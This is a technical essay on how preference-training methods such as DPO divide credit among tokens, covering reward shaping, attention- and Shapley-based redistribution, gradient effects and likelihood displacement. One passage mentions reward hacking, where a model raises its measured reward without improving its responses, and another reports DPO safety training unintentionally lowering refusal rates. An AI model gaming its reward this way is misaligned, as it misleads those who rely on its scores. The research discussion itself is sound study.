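A word can be right in one sentence and wrong in another, so its reward may depend on all the text before it. If it does, even a complete set of comparisons can't determine the reward for each token, although the same words appear in many responses. A large family of alternative rewards would fit the comparisons equally well. In reinforcement learning, potential-based shaping describes this family exactly.

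Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the response up to and including token $t$, so that $s_0$ is the prompt alone. Choose any function $\Phi$, the potential, that assigns a number to every partial text and 0 to every finished response. Then replace each reward with

$$r'_t = r_t + \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1}).$$

When we add up the new rewards, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first one remains:

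$$\sum_t r'_t = \sum_t r_t - \Phi(s_0).$$

Both responses in a pair start from the same prompt, so $\Phi(s_0)$ also cancels when we subtract one total from the other. The potential can add reward at one token and subtract it again at a later one. If the potential is 0 at the prompt, 1 after the first token, 2 after the second and 0 at the end, the rewards (0, 0, 2) become (1, 1, 0). If it is instead 3 after the first token and 1 after the second, they become (3, −2, 1).

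Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding potential-based rewards to guide a learning system never changes which behaviour is best. Such a reward is computed by assigning a value to each state, then subtracting the current state's value from the discounted value of the next. Without further assumptions about the task, no other form of added reward has that guarantee, and they traced some well-known "bugs" in reward design to other kinds of bonuses.

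In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked which rewards a learner could recover from unlimited data of a given kind. They call a reward partially identifiable when several candidates fit the data equally well. They proved that comparisons of complete sequences, with the same kind of noise as in the Bradley-Terry model, determine the reward only up to potential-based shaping and arbitrary changes to steps that never occur. The potential used for shaping must have the same value at every starting point. Annotators of language models compare only answers to the same prompt, so in that setting its starting value can differ between prompts.

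For text, potential-based shaping can turn any division of the total rewards among tokens into any other, as long as each token's reward depends only on the text so far. A partial response contains its own history, so the running difference between two sets of token rewards with the same totals can serve as the potential.

Skalse and colleagues assume that a learner knows the exact probability of every preference and that annotators follow the noise model perfectly. They consider the second assumption unlikely to hold in practice, and a typical preference dataset is far from meeting the first. A similar limit applies when rewards are inferred from behaviour without any comparisons. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that behaviour identifies a reward only up to shaping and changes to zero-probability events. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part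 II* (2026), this holds however rich the data are. Identifying the reward more precisely requires restricting its form or adopting a convention that fixes the shaping potential.

### What DPO's log-ratios measure

DPO may seem to escape the ambiguity, because a trained model has one definite log-ratio for each token. Rafailov and colleagues worked out which division of the reward these log-ratios represent when the model is optimal:

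$$\beta\,\ell_t = r_t + V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the value of a partial text, which measures the reward still to come if the optimal model finishes it, allowing for the penalty on moving away from the reference model. A finished response has a value of 0. For any other text,

$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(r(s,a)+V(s'))/\beta},$$

where $a$ runs over the possible next tokens and $s'$ is the text with $a$ added. The first equation is potential-based shaping with $V$ as the potential. Its right-hand side is the token's optimal advantage, the amount by which writing the token improves on the prospects just before it.

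Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model opens a response with A or B, each with probability 0.5. It always follows A with content that has a reward of 1, and B with content that has a reward of 0. The opening words themselves have no reward. The value is then 1 after A and 0 after B, and the value of the prompt is $\log(0.5e + 0.5)$, or 0.620.

| Part of the response | Reward | Change in value | Optimal log-ratio |
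|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 − 0.620 | 0.380 |
| Content after A | 1 | 0 − 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 − 0.620 | −0.620 |
| Content after B | 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |

The log-ratios assign all the credit to the opening word, although all the reward is in the content. The totals for the two responses differ by 1 whether we add up the rewards or the log-ratios, so both imply that annotators prefer the first response with probability 0.731. If A is "Sure" and B is "Sorry", the log-ratios would highlight "Sure" even if annotators cared only about the help that follows.

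This division makes sense for training because the reference model already writes the good content every time it opens with A, so there is nothing to improve after that point. The optimal model only raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.731. The log-ratios accurately describe how the two models differ, but reading them as the annotators' reasons would be misleading.

The credit also shifts when the reference model's probabilities change, even if the annotators' preferences stay the same. If the model followed A with the good content only half the time, and otherwise with content worth 0, the log-ratios would be 0.263 for A and 0.380 for the good content. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) shows that token-level credit depends on the wording of a reasoning step and on how the tokeniser splits it, while the credit for the complete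 step does not. For example, if a tokeniser splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", and the model almost always writes "berra" after "Can", nearly all of the credit for the name goes to "Can".

DPO produces a single division of reward among tokens because a model's next-token probabilities must add up to 1 at every position, which fixes the potential. Fixing it this way is a convention and adds no information about the annotators. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) similarly uses the log of a model's action probabilities as one representative of a class of rewards that would all produce the same behaviour.

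A real model won't match the optimum exactly, and Rafailov and colleagues note that how close its learned advantage comes to the true one depends on the training data. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) shows a pair in which DPO gave the tokens nearly uniform rewards, except for lower rewards on several errors, such as a wrong "13". These rewards look much less selective than those in the edited summary Rafailov and colleagues published, but this is a single example, chosen to illustrate the advantages of a rival method.

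How annotators judge responses adds another ambiguity. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers people who judge by regret, or how far each choice fell short of the best one available. In the example, such a person would score B at −1 for giving up the good content, while someone who adds up rewards would score the good content at 1. Both would score everything else at 0 and prefer the first response with probability 0.731. If developers fit the summed-reward formula to labels based on regret, they recover the optimal advantage and may mistake it for the reward. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that the regret model makes rewards easier to identify, but developers would first need reason to believe that annotators judge this way.

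### Dividing a reward by attention

In reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, developers have a score for each complete response and can decide for themselves how to distribute it. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this with Attention-Based Credit. The reward model reads the finished response and produces a score $R$ from its last position. They take the attention weights from that position in the last layer, average them over the attention heads and rescale them to sum to 1 over the response. A token with attention weight $\alpha_t$ then receives

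$$r_t = \alpha_t R.$$

With a score of 2 and attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the token rewards are (1, 1, 0). The standard procedure assigns the whole score to the last token, which gives (0, 0, 2). Attention weighting cannot produce (3, −2, 1), because the weights are never negative. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that when a response has both good and bad parts and the reward model attends to both, the method treats them alike.

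They prove that a model that is optimal for the redistributed reward is also optimal for the original one. In the proof, the potential is the score multiplied by the share of attention on the tokens so far. The proof doesn't require the shares to come from attention. A developer could use random numbers or put all the weight on commas. As long as the weights for each response add up to 1, every response keeps its total reward, and the model with the highest expected total stays the same. This argument from totals also holds when the weights depend on the finished response, as attention weights do. The published proof doesn't address this dependence, although a potential should depend only on the text so far.

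The guarantee makes the method safe to use, but it holds for every possible division, so it is not evidence that the attention-based division matches what the annotators rewarded.

Chan and colleagues' experiments are more informative because they include a control that spreads the same total reward evenly over the tokens. The table shows the average reward during training.

| Task | Score paid at the end | Even spread | Attention |
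|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

In dialogue, spreading the reward evenly across tokens produced about 86% of the gain, so most of the benefit came simply from rewarding every token. In film reviews, spreading the reward evenly did worse than giving it all at the end, while dividing it by attention weights did clearly better, which suggests that the weights carried useful information. That information came from the reward model, here a classifier of positive and negative reviews, and it could help training without matching anyone's reasons for liking a review.

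Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, replace attention with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. They measure how much adding each piece of text to the pieces before it changes the reward model's score, averaged over all possible orders. Shapley values can be negative, and they are the only division that satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. In practice, Cao, Zhang and colleagues approximate them. They report faster training and higher final rewards than with attention.

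Their method has the same guarantee about the optimal model, so the guarantee is no reason to prefer either one. The Shapley values also depend on how the reward model scores a text with pieces missing. Cao and colleagues leave the gaps blank, although they say it would ideally be better to have the language model fill them in. The same score could be divided differently depending on which is done. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025), which also uses attention to divide a final reward among the steps before it, calls recovering the true immediate rewards from delayed ones alone "infeasible with current methods".

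### What can narrow the ambiguity

Token credit is ambiguous because a token's reward may depend on all the text before it and because annotators compare only complete responses. Some of the ambiguity would go away if the reward depended on less of the preceding text or if annotators also compared partial responses.

Pairs that differ in one word can show how much the rewards for those two words differ. In "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney", the first three words are the same and follow the same text, so their rewards cancel. If 88.1% of a large group of annotators prefer the first sentence, the reward for "Canberra" at that point exceeds the reward for "Sydney" by 2, assuming that ending the response has no reward of its own. Shaping can't alter this difference because it changes both rewards by the same amount. The two rewards could still be 2 and 0, or 1 and −1.

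The result is weaker if the differing word comes first. In "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital", the shared words follow different openings, so their rewards may differ too. The preference could come from "Sydney" or from "capital", since "Sydney is the largest city" would have been true. An analyst can assign the whole difference to the city names by assuming that "is the capital" has the same reward in both sentences. More pairs can test the stronger assumption that every word has the same reward in every context. That assumption is wrong if annotators prefer "Sydney is the largest city" to "Canberra is the largest city".

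Annotators could also compare unfinished responses. Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of fragments, including single steps, rule out reward shaping and determine the reward for every step that can occur. The proof assumes that people judge only the fragment in front of them. Someone who sees only "Sydney" after a question about the capital may mark it down because of the sentence it is likely to become. The label would then include a prediction of what comes next, as the advantage does.

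Another approach assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with $p$ features and comparisons that record the strength of each preference, $p+1$ well-chosen examples are enough to find the weights in the best case. Suppose the features are accuracy and length. If annotators prefer a long, accurate answer to a short, inaccurate one 88.1% of the time, the two feature weights add up to 2. If they also prefer a short, accurate answer to the short, inaccurate one 81.8% of the time, accuracy has a weight of 1.5 and length has a weight of 0.5.

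The short, accurate answer is needed to separate the weight on accuracy from the weight on length. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, for rewards of this form, comparisons constrain only the directions in which the features of the available examples differ. If accurate answers are always longer, even millions of pairs will determine only the sum of the two weights. Extending the approach to individual words would mean treating each word as a feature with a fixed reward, but "Canberra" is a good answer when the question is about Australia's capital and a bad one when it is about New Zealand's.

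Sparsity, the assumption that only a few things matter, also narrows the choice. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, search the infinitely many rewards that fit a known pattern of behaviour for one that changes as rarely as possible over time, or for one built from as few features as possible. For the three-token response, favouring the fewest non-zero rewards excludes (1, 1, 0) and (3, −2, 1) but leaves (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2) tied. Favouring the smallest sum of squares would instead give each token two thirds of a point. Sparsity is plausible when one wrong digit ruins a calculation, but it is a poor assumption for data like those of Blank and colleagues, where the signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset.

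*TokenRatio* (2026) assumes that a Bradley-Terry preference applies at every token position, which lets it turn one label into a training signal for each position. But the annotator made only one comparison, so the signal at each position is only as reliable as that assumption.

According to *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a learner with outcome labels can observe each step but not whether it was correct. Labels on individual steps supply that missing information. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) treats finding a faulty step from the final answer alone as a search over all possible locations. It estimates that step labels reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of about 6.7 for a chain of 20 steps and about 21.7 for 100 steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models trained on step labels were better than those trained on outcome labels at picking a correct maths solution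 from 500 attempts, at every dataset size tested.

Developers can train a good model from preference labels without finding out which tokens earned the preference. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcome labels are nearly as good as step labels for learning how to act, in that the extra data needed grows at most polynomially with the number of steps. The data must cover the steps that the trained model will take, and the result extends to preference pairs and DPO. The theorem bounds the error in a model's expected total reward, not in the reward of each step. A learner that estimates step rewards of (1, 1, 0) when the true rewards are (0, 0, 2) has made no error by this measure, because both total 2.

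Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage function of any model, not just the optimal one, can serve as an optimal source of step rewards. In the example with A and B, if there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the openings have advantages of 0.5 and −0.5 under a model that chooses each half the time, and 0.1 and −0.9 under a model that chooses A 90% of the time. Both sets of rewards are valid for training, but they suggest quite different explanations of why the first response won.

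An experiment can measure a token's effect more directly. In the procedure Zhang (2026) describes in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, the experimenter returns to the state just before the token, has the same model continue from both the original token and a replacement, and scores the results in the same way. The average difference in score is an unbiased estimate of the token's effect compared with that replacement. Using a different replacement or a different model for the continuation would measure a different effect.

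Records alone may not even show whether an effect is positive or negative. In Zhang's example, a hidden coin toss decides which of two actions a system takes, and every recorded attempt succeeds. The records fit a world where the first action always works and the second would work only half the time, but they fit the reverse equally well.

With preference data, the experiment requires new responses and someone to judge them. It takes much less work where a program can check the answers. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) samples 32 responses to each problem, marks each as right or wrong, and gives a model some of them as context for estimating, partway through another response, the chance that it will succeed. The estimates become more accurate as the model receives more scored alternatives, though with diminishing returns, whereas a preference pair offers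 only one alternative to each response.

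## How a token's weight relates to the change in the model

A preference label doesn't show which tokens made a response preferred, but a developer can compute exactly how much each token contributes to the training step. The token's weight in the loss sets that share. How far the token's probability will have moved by the end of training is much less certain.

### The gradient of the weighted loss

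Write $M$ for the weighted margin between the two responses:

$$M = \beta \sum_{t \in y_w} w_t\,\ell_t \;-\; \beta \sum_{t \in y_l} w_t\,\ell_t .$$

The loss is $-\log\sigma(M)$, and its derivative with respect to $M$ is $-\sigma(-M)$. Because the reference model is frozen, the gradient of a log-ratio $\ell_t$ is simply the gradient of $\log\pi(y_t)$, the token's log-probability under the model in training. The chain rule then gives

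$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_w = -\beta\,\sigma(-M)\Big[\sum_{t \in y_w} w_t \nabla\log\pi(y_t) \;-\; \sum_{t \in y_l} w_t \nabla\log\pi(y_t)\Big].$$

Each token contributes its own gradient, multiplied by its weight and by a factor that every token in the pair shares. If two tokens have weights of 1 and 0.5, the first token's gradient is multiplied by twice as much as the second's. In this narrow sense, the weight is faithful to the training signal. Huang and colleagues derive this gradient for AttentionPO, and Dutulescu and colleagues for GAW-PO.

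The formula treats the weights as constants. SparsePO's mask changes during training, but it doesn't depend on the language model's parameters, so it still multiplies the language model's gradient. It also multiplies the gradient of the KL term if both terms share a mask. If they have separate masks, each token has two coefficients, so no single number describes its contribution to the gradient step.

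Token weights can't be compared directly between pairs, because a token's coefficient also depends on $\sigma(-M)$, a factor shared by all tokens in a pair. This factor is 0.5 when the margin $M$ is 0 and 0.047 when it is 3. A token with a weight of 1 in a pair with a margin of 3 therefore has a smaller coefficient than a token with a weight of 0.2 in a pair with a margin of 0. Heatmaps of the weights on the same colour scale would make the first token look more important.

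The optimiser also alters the step. Huang, Dutulescu and their colleagues all train with versions of AdamW, which rescales the gradient separately for each parameter. So although a token's weight is an exact coefficient in the gradient, the parameters don't change in proportion to that gradient.

### Unlikely tokens get a stronger push

A coefficient of 1 has little effect if the gradient it multiplies is tiny. The gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the logits is $1-p$ for the token itself and $-p_j$ for every other vocabulary item $j$. The absolute values add up to

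$$(1-p) + \sum_{j} p_j = 2(1-p).$$

A token with a probability of 0.99 and a weight of 1 has a gradient of size 0.02 at the logits. A token with a probability of 0.20 and a weight of 0.3 has a gradient of 0.48, 24 times as large. After "Canberra is the", a model may already be almost certain of "capital", so that word would have a very small gradient even if it had the highest weight in the response.

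Backpropagation carries this push into the rest of the network, where its size can change. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo et al., 2025) proves bounds on the resulting gradient for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to the same question. Under mild assumptions about the network, the size of a single token's gradient at any layer lies between two multiples of $|w|(1-p)$, where $w$ is the token's coefficient and $p$ is its probability. The bounds depend on the weight and the probability only through this product, but they can be far apart, so tokens with the same product may still have quite different gradients.

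The same pattern appears during preference training. In *ConfPO*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to compute the size of each token's gradient in a small sample of responses. Most gradients were small and a few were very large. Gradient size had a strong negative correlation with the token's probability in both preferred and rejected responses.

ConfPO therefore trains only on tokens whose probability is below the average for their response. Yoon and colleagues describe these tokens as critical to the preference. In one of their examples, which asks for the largest of five numbers, the selected tokens include the wrong answer, "1". But the size of a token's gradient doesn't depend on the preference label, so a predictable phrase has a small gradient even if annotators dislike it, and an unusual phrase in a good answer has a large one.

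Yang, Luo and colleagues draw nearly the opposite practical conclusion. They think unlikely tokens have too much influence on training, so they give each token a weight that rises with its probability. On logic puzzles, this improved the results of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model by 35.9% over ordinary GRPO. The two methods use different losses and tasks, so both conclusions can be right. But one method trains only on unlikely tokens, the other reduces their weight, and both papers report gains, so better performance is weak evidence that the highly weighted tokens are the ones that matter. In the second method, a low weight compensates for a token's large gradient and doesn't measure its relevance.

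*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that tokens with a probability below 0.2 produced a gradient 409% of the size of the full gradient, compared with 50% for tokens with a probability above 0.8. The gradient from a subset of tokens can be larger than the full gradient because gradients in different directions partly cancel when added together.

Equal weights don't produce equal changes in the model. The simplest example is standard DPO, which gives every token a weight of 1. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and found that most tokens' log-ratios were between −2.5 and 2.5. But the lowest one in a response was typically around −10, meaning the token had become about 22,000 times less likely. Im and colleagues suggest that the large gradients of unlikely tokens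 may cause these outliers.

### A low weight can permit a large change

In the main reward term, the weight only multiplies the log-ratio. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a log-ratio of 4 adds as much to a response's reward as a token with a weight of 2 and a log-ratio of 1. The first token has become about 55 times as likely, and the second about 2.7 times as likely. If a developer lowers a token's weight, the model can still reach the same reward by changing that token's probability more.

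Early in training, this is unlikely to happen. All the log-ratios start at 0, and a larger weight means a stronger push. If two tokens had independent gradients of the same size and weights of 2 and 0.5, the first token's log-ratio would move four times as fast. But the theory behind these losses describes the best possible model, where the relationship is reversed.

Christopoulou and colleagues derive SparsePO from an objective in which the mask multiplies the KL penalty at each position. The best solution is

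$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\beta\,m(s)}\right),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of writing token $a$ after the text $s$. The mask $m(s)$ divides the value, so a lower mask exaggerates the differences between tokens. The derivation assumes that the mask depends only on the preceding text, which means that all candidates for the next token share it.

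Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to two candidates, their values differ by 1, and $\beta$ is 1. The better candidate then has a probability of 0.731 if the mask is 1 and 0.982 if the mask is 0.25. The gap between the two log-ratios is 1 in the first case and 4 in the second. Multiplying each gap by its mask gives 1, so the difference in reward is the same in both cases, although the model with the mask of 0.25 has changed far more.

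A larger mask value therefore strengthens the token's direct push in the gradient, but it also restrains the model more in the objective. These effects conflict most clearly when the mask is exactly 0, as it often is in SparsePO. The token then gets no direct push, so its probability can change only through its connections with other tokens. Yet the objective doesn't penalise any change at that position, so the ideal model would choose the best candidate with certainty. The derivation excludes this case by requiring every mask value to exceed a small positive number, but the ReLU in the mask network doesn't enforce that.

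Christopoulou and colleagues intended the restraint. They want only the few tokens that indicate the preference to stay close to the reference model, which leaves the rest free to move away from it. On this reading, a heatmap of the mask highlights the words where the model should change least. However, their loss penalises divergence on the chosen response and rewards it on the rejected one, so a high mask value holds the model near the reference at a chosen token but drives it away at a rejected one.

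The film-review experiments by Christopoulou and colleagues don't settle how far tokens with low mask values move. As $\beta$ increased, more of the KL mask became zero and the model diverged less from the reference. They attribute this to the zeros restricting how many tokens may diverge, but in their objective a zero removes the penalty on that token's divergence. A larger $\beta$ also strengthens the penalty on tokens whose mask isn't zero, and that alone could account for the lower divergence.

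Huang and colleagues also multiply the KL penalty by their weights. They acknowledge that this leaves the model freer to depart from the reference on unimportant tokens than on important ones, which may seem counterintuitive. They argue that important tokens dominate the implied reward and are therefore vulnerable to reward hacking, where a model raises its measured reward without improving its responses. The stricter penalty is meant to ensure that the model departs from the reference on these tokens only when the expected reward justifies the risk.

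This is a sensible reason to want a restraint, but the objective does not contain the balance it describes. The reward applies to the whole response and only the penalty contains the weights, so an important token gets a stricter penalty without a larger reward to offset it. The larger incentive appears only when the reward is rewritten in terms of the optimal model. And if the defence is right, it is a reason to limit how much important tokens change, which makes a high weight a poor sign that a token has changed a lot. Huang and colleagues also write, in their analysis of the gradient, that the model learns more on higher-weighted tokens. This is true of the coefficients in a single step, other things being equal, but their account of the penalty implies the opposite at the optimum.

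It is also unclear how closely a trained model approaches that optimum. Huang and colleagues can't solve their objective exactly, so they bound the distance between the true solution and their approximation. The bound tightens as the weights become more equal and distinguish less between tokens. For one of their models, the largest attention share in a chosen response averaged 0.0915 and the response length averaged 357 tokens, which corresponds to a weight of roughly 33. With responses of that length, the bound would fall below 1, the greatest distance possible, only if no log-ratio exceeded about 0.00002. The bound is therefore not informative for weights this uneven.

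### Shared parameters and likelihood displacement

So far, each token's probability could have been a separate dial. In a real model, all tokens depend on the same parameters, and a push on one moves others. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of token $t$'s log-probability and $\eta$ the learning rate. For a small step of ordinary gradient descent, the log-probability of any token $z$, in any context, changes by approximately

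$$\Delta\log\pi(z) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-M)\Big[\sum_{t \in y_w} w_t\, g_t\cdot g_z \;-\; \sum_{t \in y_l} w_t\, g_t\cdot g_z\Big].$$

If $z$ is one of the tokens in the pair, its own weight appears in only one term of this sum. For a pair of 200-token responses, the sum has 399 other terms. A token's probability can therefore change even if the token has a weight of 0 or appears in neither response.

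Yang, Luo and colleagues found that these cross-effects can be strong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on one group of tokens at a time. Training only on tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than training on those likely tokens did. In an ordinary GRPO step, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 that should have become more likely did, so for these tokens the intended direction of change did not predict the actual direction.

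Preference training can make the chosen response less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. DPO rewards a wider gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and the gap can widen while both fall, provided the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability goes to other responses. The paper calls the displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

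To isolate the effect, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement and that have single-token answers. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred answers, then trained it with DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Preference | Preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
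|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", as well as a variant of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes" and "Yeah", as well as variants of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No" and "Never", as well as variants of "sure" |

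Each response here has only one token, so it is clear which tokens should get the weight. A heatmap would correctly highlight "No" and "Never", but it could not show that the model had become more likely to answer "Yes", because neither response contains that word.

This happens because a model computes each word's logit by comparing an internal summary of the text so far with a vector for that word. Suppose the summary is a single number $h$, and each word's logit is $h$ times a multiplier, plus a fixed constant. The multipliers are 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never", and the words start with probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%. To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves $h$ in the direction of −1 minus −1.5, which is positive. If $h$ rises by 0.5, "Never" falls to 21.1%, as intended, but "No" also falls, to 54.3%, and "Yes" rises to 24.6%. "Yes" gains because the multipliers for "No"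 and "Never" mostly cancel when subtracted, and the small difference left has the same sign as the multiplier for "Yes".

This example keeps the word vectors fixed. Razin and colleagues let them change too, in a simplified model where training can adjust every hidden state freely. They find that displacement tends to be worse when the hidden states of the two responses are similar. Their measure is the CHES score (short for centered hidden embedding similarity). With $H_w$ for the sum of the chosen response's hidden states and $H_l$ for that of the rejected response, it is

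$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \lVert H_w\rVert^2 .$$

They tested it by ranking the pairs in two preference datasets, training on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and tracking the probability of the chosen responses. In one dataset, UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement. Training on the lowest-scoring pairs made the chosen responses more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, did not identify the harmful pairs, so two responses can be worded differently and still interfere strongly inside the model.

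The most serious result comes from safety training, where Razin and colleagues used DPO solely to make two models refuse unsafe prompts. They built preference pairs from the models' own responses, favouring refusals. The models already refused often, so in more than 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals, and a reward model selected the better one. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on test prompts. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall.

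These models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the experiments used DPO without token weights. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so displacement may be benign in many cases. But token weights alone would not remove the problem. They change the size of the terms in the sum above, while the model's internal representations determine how much each pair of tokens interacts.

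Researchers still disagree about the cause. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several studies attribute it to similar responses but measure similarity in different ways. Im and colleagues argue that the DPO loss does nothing to preserve the combined probability of the two responses, so responses outside the pair can accidentally gain probability. They added a penalty that keeps this total, adjusted for length, close to its starting value. With this penalty, the chosen responses kept roughly their original likelihood in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's win rate on an instruction-following benchmark was 25.0%, compared with 21.7% under ordinary DPO, and its average change on general benchmarks went from a loss of 3.25 points to a gain of 3.04.

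Im and colleagues also found that much of the lost likelihood came from the few outlier tokens with very low log-ratios. They think this explains why a model can write better responses even as the preferred responses in its training data become less likely. A response's total probability may therefore fall because of a handful of tokens, so the fall is weak evidence about the others. To find out where the probability goes, *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) measures the probability of paraphrased and reformatted versions of the preferred responses. These versions are never used for training.

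### Weights that estimate interference

Penalising a rejected token also makes the chosen response less likely when their gradients agree, so in GAW-PO, Dutulescu and colleagues lighten the penalty on such tokens. Razin and colleagues discard whole pairs that interfere in this way, while GAW-PO keeps every pair and weakens the most harmful penalties.

The three-word example shows why this can help. If we halve the weight on "Never" and keep the rest of the step the same, $h$ rises by only 0.225. "No" then falls to 58.5% instead of 54.3%, and "Yes" rises to 15.3% instead of 24.6%. The weight on "No" is 1 in both cases, so the difference in its probability comes entirely from the weight on "Never". The drawback of the lighter penalty is that "Never" falls only to 26.2%.

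Dutulescu and colleagues also correct for the effect of probability on gradient size. They divide each chosen token's gradient by $2(1-p)$ before combining the gradients into the reference direction. This correction affects only the scores. During training, every chosen token has a weight of 1, and the surprising ones still produce the largest gradients.

A GAW-PO weight can also protect something outside the pair. The chosen response in the same pair determined the score for about 79% of rejected tokens, but the average direction over the whole dataset determined it for the other 21%. The chosen response therefore may not explain a low weight.

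Results at low values of $\beta$, which let the model move further from the reference, are consistent with the interference account. Standard DPO performed best with $\beta$ at about 0.02 and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002, where GAW-PO had its highest average. Penalties on useful tokens would cause this kind of collapse, but GAW-PO's lighter overall penalty could also explain some of its stability.

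The scores measure only interference with chosen responses, not whether a penalty would raise the probability of an unwanted answer that appears in neither the chosen nor the rejected response, such as "Yes" in the experiments with "No" and "Never".

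## Published token weights and what happens when they are replaced

Researchers who propose a weighting method usually defend its weights by colouring text to show that words that look relevant have heavy weights, and by reporting that a model trained with the weights scores higher on benchmarks than one trained without them. To judge this evidence, a reader also needs to know how other weights would have looked on the same text and how well a model trained with them would have scored.

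### What the colours stand for

Christopoulou and colleagues publish heatmaps of two film reviews, made with a GPT-2 model that they trained to write positive ones. When they used separate masks for the log-ratios and the KL terms, only phrases that express an opinion, such as "watch it again", stood out in the chosen review. A single shared mask highlighted more words and was slightly noisier. With TDPO, whose loss is the same as theirs when every mask value is 1, every word had some colour.

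These colours show each token's log-ratio multiplied by its mask value, then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A word can therefore be dark because the mask selected it or because its probability changed a lot. Plain DPO, which has no mask, already favours some opinion words. In its heatmap of the same two reviews, Christopoulou and colleagues found high log-ratios on "pretty" and "weak", along with scattered words that seemed unrelated. Seeing what the mask adds would require a picture of the mask values alone.

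The KL heatmaps have a similar problem. Christopoulou and colleagues multiplied these values by the mask too, so a mask value of 0 hides any divergence, however large. They interpret a pale word as one where the model stayed close to the reference model, but the model may have moved far from it without a penalty.

Huang and colleagues average each token's attention weight over the whole training set, which avoids picking flattering examples. They list the ten tokens with the highest averages, excluding tokens that occur fewer than 100 times. For chosen responses, one model's list includes "True", "Neutral", "False" and "No", and the other's includes "YES", "(Note" and "doesn". Huang and colleagues describe most of the first model's top tokens as words of binary judgement.

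However, the weights in this list are shares of a response, before the loss multiplies them by the response's length. The average share is 0.2 in a 5-token response and 0.0037 in a 269-token response, the average length of that model's chosen responses. "True" has an average share of 0.124, which would give it a below-average weight of 0.62 in the loss for the 5-token response and a weight of 33 for the 269-token response. Words such as "True" and "Neutral" often make up the whole answer to a classification question, so the list may partly rank words by how short their responses are. The top token in the rejected responses, "Ye", has an average share of 0.82, so it probably occurs mostly in responses of a few tokens.

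For both models, seven of the top ten tokens in chosen responses are also in the top ten for rejected responses. "True" could still be the deciding word in a particular pair, but the list can't show whether it helped or hurt a response in that pair. Huang and colleagues don't claim that it can. They call the interpretability of attention an open debate and say they don't assume that attention is interpretable.

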